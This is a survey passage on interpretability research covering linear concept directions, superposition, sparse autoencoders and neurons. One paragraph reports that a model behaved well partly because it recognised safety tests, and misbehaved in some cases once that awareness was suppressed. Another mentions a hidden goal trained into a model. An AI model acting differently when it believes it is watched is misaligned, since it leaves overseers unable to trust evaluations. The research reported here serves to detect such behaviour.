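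Jiang and colleagues therefore gave a second argument, for texts that determine whether the next word is male or female. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, so the log-odds should be very large. Gradient descent, which trains the network in small steps that reduce its error, can always reduce the error a little more by making the offsets longer. If the context vectors are held fixed, every male-to-female offset turns towards the direction that separates the female contexts from the male ones by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts, not on the word pair, so the cosine similarity between any two offsets approaches 1. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start out equally long and at right angles to one another, the difference between the female and male context vectors ends up pointing the same way too.

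The proof covers only a small part of the real problem, the case of one concept and two contexts that give no information about anything else. In simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on each other in random ways, the average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 0.997. Jiang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 by comparing the average offset between translated sentences with the offsets between word pairs. The offsets were more similar for matching languages than for unrelated concepts, but the similarity was much lower than in the simulations.

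The assumption that one token reveals every concept is also unrealistic. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relaxed it and found that the final activation is approximately

$$h\approx A\,\big[\log P(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

where $c_i$ runs over all combinations of the hidden concepts, and the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ are the same for every text. The approximation becomes exact only as the text and the next token together leave no doubt about the concepts, so this result weakens the assumption without removing it.

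### Reading, steering and the choice of angles

Jiang and colleagues adapted their definition of a linear concept from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. For Park and colleagues, a concept is something that can change while everything else stays the same. A counterfactual pair consists of two tokens that differ only in the concept, such as $Y(0)$ = "king" and $Y(1)$ = "queen". The concept $W$ has the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ if every such pair satisfies

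$$\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))=\alpha\,\bar\gamma_W,\qquad \alpha>0$$

$\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair, so the offsets must be parallel but can differ in length. The softmax formula then makes $h\cdot\bar\gamma_W$ proportional to the log-odds of the concept, so $\bar\gamma_W$ is a linear probe.

It can be the wrong vector to steer with, however. In the four-word example, adding the gender offset (1, 0) to $h$ raises the score of "queen" by 1 and that of "reine" by 2. But it also raises "roi" by 1, so the output becomes more French as well as more female. Adding (1, −1) raises "queen" and "reine" by 1 each and leaves the other two alone. Park and colleagues write $\bar\lambda_W$ for a steering vector of this kind. It has to satisfy

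$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0\quad\text{and}\quad\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary freely of $W$. Here the vector that reads gender and the vector that changes it are 45 degrees apart.

Training doesn't determine these angles. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$ leaves all the dot products, and so all the probabilities, unchanged. One such matrix keeps the gender offset at (1, 0) and moves the French offset from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The angle between the concepts changes from 45 to 90 degrees, but the model's output stays the same for every text. Cosine similarities between concept directions at this layer therefore have no guaranteed meaning. Parallel vectors stay parallel under such a change, so whether a concept has a direction at all is a better-defined question. *Beyond the Black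 Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

To give the angles a meaning, Park and colleagues proposed measuring them so that concepts that vary freely of each other come out at right angles. They call a dot product with this property a causal inner product, and use the version

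$$\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\bar\gamma_W^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z$$

The matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ records how much each coordinate of the unembeddings varies over the vocabulary, and how the coordinates vary together. The justification is that learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French gives almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. For the four words above,

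$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

and the inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 4 − 4 = 0, as intended. Multiplying the gender offset by the inverse matrix gives (4, −4), which points the same way as the steering vector (1, −1). The same matrix that fixes the angles thus converts a probe into a steering vector. This conversion is useful because word pairs that differ in one concept are easy to collect, while whole texts that differ in only one concept are not.

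Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in Llama 2, including verb forms, plurals and four pairs of languages. For every concept except the part-whole relation, a word pair's offset aligned with the average of the other pairs' offsets much better than random pairs' offsets did. Adding the concept vectors also steered the model's output. With the prompt "Long live the", adding a modest amount of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding more moved "king" out of the top five. The vector did not change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

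Most pairs of unrelated concepts were also nearly orthogonal, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt d$. Activations in this version of Llama 2 have 4,096 dimensions, so even random vectors would typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Lee and colleagues cite later work that raised this objection and found that rescaling by the covariance, known as whitening, can itself make random vectors nearly orthogonal.

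A follow-up study has a similar problem. Park, Choe and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal", and tested more than 900 of them in Gemma and Llama 3. As they predicted, the offset from "animal" to "mammal" was nearly at right angles to the vector for "animal". But if a random vector $r$ takes the place of "animal" as a control, the dot product is

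$$(v_{\text{mammal}}-r)\cdot r = v_{\text{mammal}}\cdot r-\lVert r\rVert^2\approx-\lVert r\rVert^2$$

which cannot be near zero, so the control fails whatever the model has learned.

The objection doesn't apply to the alignment of word pairs within a concept. If the offsets were random, the offset from "king" to "queen" would be nearly at right angles to the offset from "man" to "woman", and it isn't. However, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the definition requires pairs of single tokens that differ in the concept, so it can't be applied to a concept like truthfulness, which has no such pairs.

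### How alignment develops during training

Jiang and colleagues' theorems describe the limit of endless training, when the offsets are perfectly parallel. Offsets in real networks rarely get that far, and may become less parallel as training goes on. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a small case exactly from start to finish. Their data has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). With $s$ and $c$ equal to +1 or −1, the average activation for each of the four classes, measured from the overall average, is

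$$z=s\,u_S+c\,u_C+sc\,u_{SC}$$

The vectors $u_S$ and $u_C$ are the contributions of shape and colour. The vector $u_{SC}$ is an interaction, something peculiar to the combination. All three are at right angles. Going from circle to square means adding $2(u_S+u_{SC})$ among red objects and $2(u_S-u_{SC})$ among blue ones, and the cosine similarity of these two offsets is

$$\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\lVert u_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert u_S\rVert^2}$$

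If the interaction vector is half as long as the shape vector, $\nu$ is 0.25 and the similarity is 0.6. A shape probe trained on red objects will then make more mistakes on blue ones than if the offsets were parallel.

Yang and colleagues showed that, in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, $\nu$ ends up at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ is the same ratio in the inputs and $\nu_y$ is the ratio in the targets that the network learns to produce. With $\nu_x=0.25$ and $\nu_y=0.01$, the final similarity is 0.90. It reaches 1 if the targets list only the shape and the colour, because $\nu_y$ is then zero. In next-token prediction, the similarity isn't guaranteed to reach 1, because the targets are noisy.

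The starting weights also affect how the similarity changes during training. If they are very small, and the offsets start out less aligned than they finish, the similarity rises almost to 1 before falling to its final value. The smaller the weights, the longer it stays near 1. Some of the directions that researchers find in trained networks might therefore become less consistent with more training.

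Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, neither ReLU nor a smooth S-shaped nonlinear function can make positively aligned offsets more aligned, and that both generally make them less aligned. When they removed the nonlinear function from the last MLP block of Gemma 4, an open language model, the offsets became better aligned for all 18 pairs of languages tested, and probes generalised at least as well for 17 of them. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. The exact results assume squared error instead of softmax, two concepts and an output layer that is always optimal, but small image networks that didn't meet these assumptions still behaved much as predicted.

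### Relations that become linear with exposure

None of this explains why the same model represents some relations linearly and others not. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied 24 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city, or a company and its chief executive. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between the subject and the answer with a single linear map,

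$$o\approx Ws+b$$

where $s$ is the subject's activation at a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation from which the model predicts the object. They estimated $W$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. This is a looser kind of linearity than a shared offset, which is the special case where $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged.

To score a map, the researchers used it to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model switched to the intended answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with these counts, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000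 times on average, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model very probably had an almost perfectly linear representation of the relation. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold.

The most interesting exception is stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time. The model evidently encodes many of these facts in a form the map doesn't capture. However, accuracy and linearity usually rise together, and the study didn't alter the training data to test whether more co-occurrences make a relation linear. Frequency could therefore be a proxy for something else, such as how well the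 model has learned the relation.

### Three features in a plane

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and people can name far more concepts than that. With superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, but this works only if few of the features are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features in a plane. Their directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

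| Active features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes back perfectly. Two active features come back at half strength, which is still enough to tell which ones are on. But if feature 2 is weaker, say 0.4, its reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from an activation with no active features.

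Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how rarely the features occur together. Shi and colleagues also put two features in a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, each active with probability $p$. ReLU recovers both unless they are active at once, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. Giving the dimension to one feature and ignoring the other produces $p$ expected errors. For $p=0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces the expected errors from 0.05 to 0.005.

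In the same example, a readout with ReLU accounts for about 95% of the variation in each feature, but the best linear readout never accounts for more than 50%, however rare the features are. A low score on a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

### How many features a layer can hold

In thousands of dimensions there is far more room than in a plane, thanks to the same fact that undermined the evidence about unrelated concepts: random directions barely overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room. They assume that the activation is a sum of $m$ feature directions in $d$ dimensions, that each feature has a strength between −1 and 1, and that at most $k$ features are active at a time. A separate linear readout must then recover every feature with an error below $\varepsilon$, for every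 permitted combination. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of dimensions that suffices and the number that is necessary are

$$d=O\big(k^2\log m\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d=\Omega\Big(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\Big)$$

$O$ and $\Omega$ mean "at most" and "at least", ignoring constant factors. The lower bound also requires $m$ to be large enough compared with $k$.

The upper bound is simple to explain. When $k$ features are active, up to $k$ small overlaps can add error to a reading. In the worst case these errors all have the same sign, so each overlap must stay below $\varepsilon/k$. The largest overlap among $m$ random directions is roughly $\sqrt{\log m/d}$, so $d$ has to be about $(k/\varepsilon)^2\log m$. The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible arrangement, including those that read a feature along a different direction from the one used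 to store it.

The upper bound implies that going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the dimensions required, while going from 10 active features to 20 quadruples them. The number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, but only if each input uses few of them. Classical results show that $d=O(k\log(m/k))$ dimensions are enough if the decoder can search for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that fits the activation, but a dot product can't do this search. Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a threshold to each linear readout doesn't help much when the readouts have to work for every combination of features.

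Other ways of counting errors give different capacities. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses layers that compute threshold functions of their features and finds a capacity that is exponential in $d/k$ when $d$ is much larger than $k\log k$. Capacity also depends on the details of the layer. If a layer detects when several features are on together, the choice of a single threshold determines whether it can handle $m$ features or only $m^{1/4}$, which is about 32 when $m$ is a million.

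Computing with features takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a layer of width $d$ can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ outputs, although it could store exponentially many features. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit's explicit designs come close to $d^2$ by applying a threshold after each stage to remove errors.

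These bounds answer the objection that networks have too few dimensions for the direction account to be true. They don't otherwise support the account, because they are derived from the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions. They also describe the best possible arrangement, which training might not find.

### The gap between the theory and the middle layers

The softmax argument applies only to the final layer's output vector, which the model multiplies with the unembeddings. Park and colleagues state that they don't address intermediate layers. But Lee and colleagues point out that most experiments find the clearest linear structure well before the final layer. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for six traits, including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, worked best at layer 15. Several studies also found spirals and other non-linear arrangements in the last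 layer, where the theory gives the most reason to expect straight lines.

Part of the gap may exist because the softmax theorems are about properties of the next token, such as its gender or language, while the sentiment of a review and the latitude of a city are properties of the text so far. By the last layer, a model may have discarded whatever doesn't help it predict the next token.

*Toy Models of Superposition* offered a reason for directions that applies to the middle layers. A neuron starts by taking a dot product with the activation, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step, while other formats would take more. This gives training a plausible incentive to produce directions, but doesn't prove that it does. Yang and colleagues' equations also cover hidden layers, but in their deep linear networks alignment either only rises or only falls from input to output,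 so it can't peak in the middle. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem.

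## Directions found without labels: sparse autoencoders

A layer that can store more features than it has dimensions could hold many that no researcher would think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find them from activations alone, without labels or a list of concepts. This avoids a problem with probes, which is that a probe trained to detect pizza returns the direction that best separates its labels even if the network has no direction for pizza. An SAE receives no labels, so if one of its directions responds to pizza, some regularity in the activations must be responsible.

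Finding nameable directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't settle whether the network represents those features, because an SAE returns directions whatever shape the data has, and people name them afterwards. Researchers have even obtained nameable directions from networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of a larger network. It takes in an activation $a$ and has to output the same activation again. Its hidden units, known as latents, far outnumber the entries in $a$, but only a few of them should be active at a time. The first half, the encoder, computes the latents:

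$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and a latent is active if the dot product of $a$ with its row, plus a constant, is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$\hat a=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the SAE's dictionary. Apart from the constant, this is the sum of scaled directions that the linear representation hypothesis describes. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the loss

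$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation.

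The directions of the three features in a plane from the previous section can serve as both the encoder and decoder of a tiny SAE. If only feature 1 is active, the latents are (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is half the activation vector. The activation has length 1, so the squared error is 0.25. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty adds 0.1, for a loss of 0.35.

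Researchers usually call the latents "features", which assumes that the network itself uses them. To name a latent, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored such descriptions by how well they distinguished 100 texts that activate the latent from 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. Many of the names are therefore only rough. The texts that activate a latent most strongly also don't show whether it fails to activate on other inputs that fit its name.

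### From a toy model to the Golden Gate Bridge

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The main dictionary had 4,096 latents, and many were much easier to describe, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

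In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published the following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and also on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

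To test its effect, the researchers held this latent at a chosen value $c$ while the model ran, which amounts to the replacement

$$a\;\longrightarrow\;a+(c-f_i)\,d_i$$

This steers the model along $d_i$ by an amount that depends on how active the latent already is. When the latent was set to ten times its highest value on ordinary text, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model steered this way. Because the latent was set so far above its normal range, the experiment provides little evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths.

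The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even though about 65% of the 34 million latents were never active in a large sample of text. Each SAE left up to about a third of the variation in the activations unexplained.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much such gaps matter. If an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual error figures understate this because each further reduction in a model's loss takes more training. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs at OpenAI, largely agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also found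 the claim plausible, though he said it is hard to convert the errors into computing power accurately, and he guessed that SAEs could be useful despite them.

### Training the same SAE twice

If a network has one definite list of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the model's sixth MLP block, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

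Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

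The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions. Among 32,768 random vectors in that space, the best match for any given vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. So the shared latents reflect something stable in the activations.

Many of the unshared latents also have clear meanings, which makes it harder to know what to conclude from them. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The paired latent in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with this one and responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words.

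Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs of the same size overlapped less as their dictionaries grew. This is evidence against the idea that the network has a very long list of features and each run finds a different sample of them, because we would then expect bigger dictionaries to contain more of the list and overlap more. The idea does fit the finding that the rarest latents were the least likely to be shared. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one of several useful ways to divide up activation space. They also mention the possibility that some features are curved and that each run approximates them with a different set of straight directions.

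The overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training, so the 42% is specific to one set-up. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty-based design, which Paulo and Belrose confirmed is more consistent than TopK. Longer training also increased the overlap.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide one latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A latent for mathematics may split into one for algebra and another for geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words beginning with "L" and with "l". They regard splitting as mostly harmless, since the narrower latents are easy to identify. However, the number of latents found depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose as well as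 on the network.

Latents can also combine several concepts. Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The loss encourages such combinations. In the three-feature example, suppose the dictionary had a fourth latent pointing along the sum of directions 1 and 2. With suitable encoder weights, that latent alone could rebuild the activation perfectly whenever features 1 and 2 were both active, cutting the loss from 0.35 to 0.1. If two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

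Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome effect, which they called absorption. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" has the direction (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its activation is (1, 1). The table compares an SAE that has one latent for each feature with an SAE whose second latent is (1, 1) scaled to length 1.

| Token | Activation | Latents, one per feature | Latents after absorption |
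|---|---|---|---|
| sand | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both tokens perfectly. But the second SAE's latent activations for "short" add up to 1.41 instead of 2, so its penalty is lower and training favours it. Its first latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, yet it does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues also found this absorption in an SAE trained on artificial data with four known features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. An SAE can therefore fail to find the true features even if each is a direction.

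The researchers looked for absorption in a real model by studying the first letter of a word, a concept with an unambiguous answer. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. No SAE had latents that identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. In the third layer, one latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the S latent typically was, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction.

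Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe direction, zeroing it had little effect. So the model relied on something close to the probe direction, which the SAE had spread over two latents.

Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of SAEs and found some absorption in every one. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Using a latent labelled "deception" to detect deception would carry the same risk, because it could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own latents. These results are evidence against treating the dictionary as the network's list of features. They are still consistent with the network representing features as directions, since a direction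 found with labels identified the feature better in this case.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE might still be useful if its latents detected or steered concepts better than other methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the rest. The supervised methods learned from these examples. For the SAE, the researchers used the latent whose description had supplied the concept.

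The detection test included deliberately misleading texts that used a related word in another sense. The steering test measured how well each method could bring the concept into answers to 10 ordinary instructions. A judge model scored the answers in the way Scherbakov and colleagues later adopted for their story vectors.

SAEs performed worse than difference-in-means vectors on both tests. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. However, Wu and colleagues tested the latents' descriptions as well as their directions. If a latent's description is wrong, it will fail even when the dictionary contains a good direction for the concept under a different description.

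Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up this possibility in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. When they used supervision to select and label the latents, the SAEs' steering scores came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. The choice of latents therefore explains some of the SAEs' poor result in AxBench. But the improvement depends on supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and fine-tuning itself scored below a plain prompt in AxBench.

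Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, had similarly disappointing results. Contrary to the team's expectations, a classifier built from a few understandable latents was generally no better than an ordinary probe at handling unfamiliar kinds of data (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). SAEs also did poorly when the team used them to make models forget things.

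Even where SAEs score well, the directions they learn may contribute little to the score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. The second froze the encoder at random values and trained only the decoder. The third let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points.

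One test put the SAE's reconstruction into the language model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The frozen versions did only modestly worse than the ordinary SAEs, and the version with slightly adjusted directions roughly matched and sometimes beat them. In another test, a classifier used just five latents to detect a concept, and the frozen versions did 3% to 8% worse than the ordinary ones.

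Half of each frozen SAE still learns from the data, so these baselines are only partly random. An encoder can learn to recognise a concept even if the decoder vector attached to it is arbitrary. Still, the results mean that good scores on these tests are not evidence that an SAE has found the network's own directions. Korznikov also worked on the 1,036 story-based concept vectors, and Scherbakov and colleagues cite this study and AxBench as reasons for returning to concepts chosen in advance.

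### Two teams change course

SAEs have been better at suggesting what to look for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. SAEs have also helped researchers uncover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. Researchers can check each of these leads by other means, so for these uses the dictionary doesn't have to be complete or match the network's own features.

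In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems with measurable results. It had already made SAEs a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know which concept they want to study. It also reports that the errors in SAE reconstructions show no sign of disappearing.

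In one example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it.

Anthropic kept the larger ambition for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the aim to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing new kinds of SAE and called the method a valuable tool.

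In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's team had shifted from its long-term project of decomposing models into interpretable components to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but much of the reason for the shift was urgency. The newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers increasingly need to inspect activations to see what a model is doing.

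## The case for single neurons

A network's own training fixes its neurons, whereas an SAE's dictionary changes with the SAE's random starting weights and the size a researcher chooses. Neurons are also the axes that the architecture singles out, which is a reason to expect them to be meaningful. Researchers looked for concepts in single neurons long before they trained SAEs. Most had given up by 2023, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this was too soon.

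### Neurons against random directions

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues did this for image networks, then repeated it with random directions in place of neurons. If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation for image $x$, the images collected for neuron $i$ are those with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where the vector $e_i$ picks out neuron $i$. For a random direction, a random vector $v$ replaces $e_i$. The random directions also produced sets of images with a clear theme, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual neurons.

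Their comparison relied on people looking at a few images and judging whether they had a theme. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled about 60,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to some 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, stripes and the colour red. The image networks they studied apply each neuron at every position in the image, which gives a map of activations. For each neuron $k$, the researchers set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. With $M_k(x)$ for the pixels above the threshold in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels that people marked as concept $c$, the score is

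$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron picks out 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and the two overlap in 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A neuron counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two 100-pixel patches need to share only eight pixels to pass.

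The researchers then randomly rotated the 256 axes of a late layer of AlexNet, an early image network. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a linear classifier does equally well on it because the classifier's weights can be rotated to match. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. On this measure, neurons match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do.

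The same year, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever found the best-known language neuron in a recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units, which they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They gave the network no labels for whether a review was favourable, yet a threshold on a single unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Holding the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote reviews made them positive or negative, so the unit affected the network's output as well as predicting sentiment. However, this was only one of the 4,096 units, and the network was trained entirely on product reviews.

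### Polysemantic neurons

Other neurons were harder to interpret. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that was strongly active on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron represents two unrelated features rather than some hidden similarity between cats and cars.

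The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must take part in more than one feature. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can also appear when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, whose directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so a dot product with either one reads that feature without interference from the other. But the second neuron has the value 0.6 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, so it looks polysemantic. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis, with no need for a dictionary larger than the layer. A polysemantic neuron is therefore evidence against the view that each neuron represents one feature, but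 not necessarily evidence for superposition.

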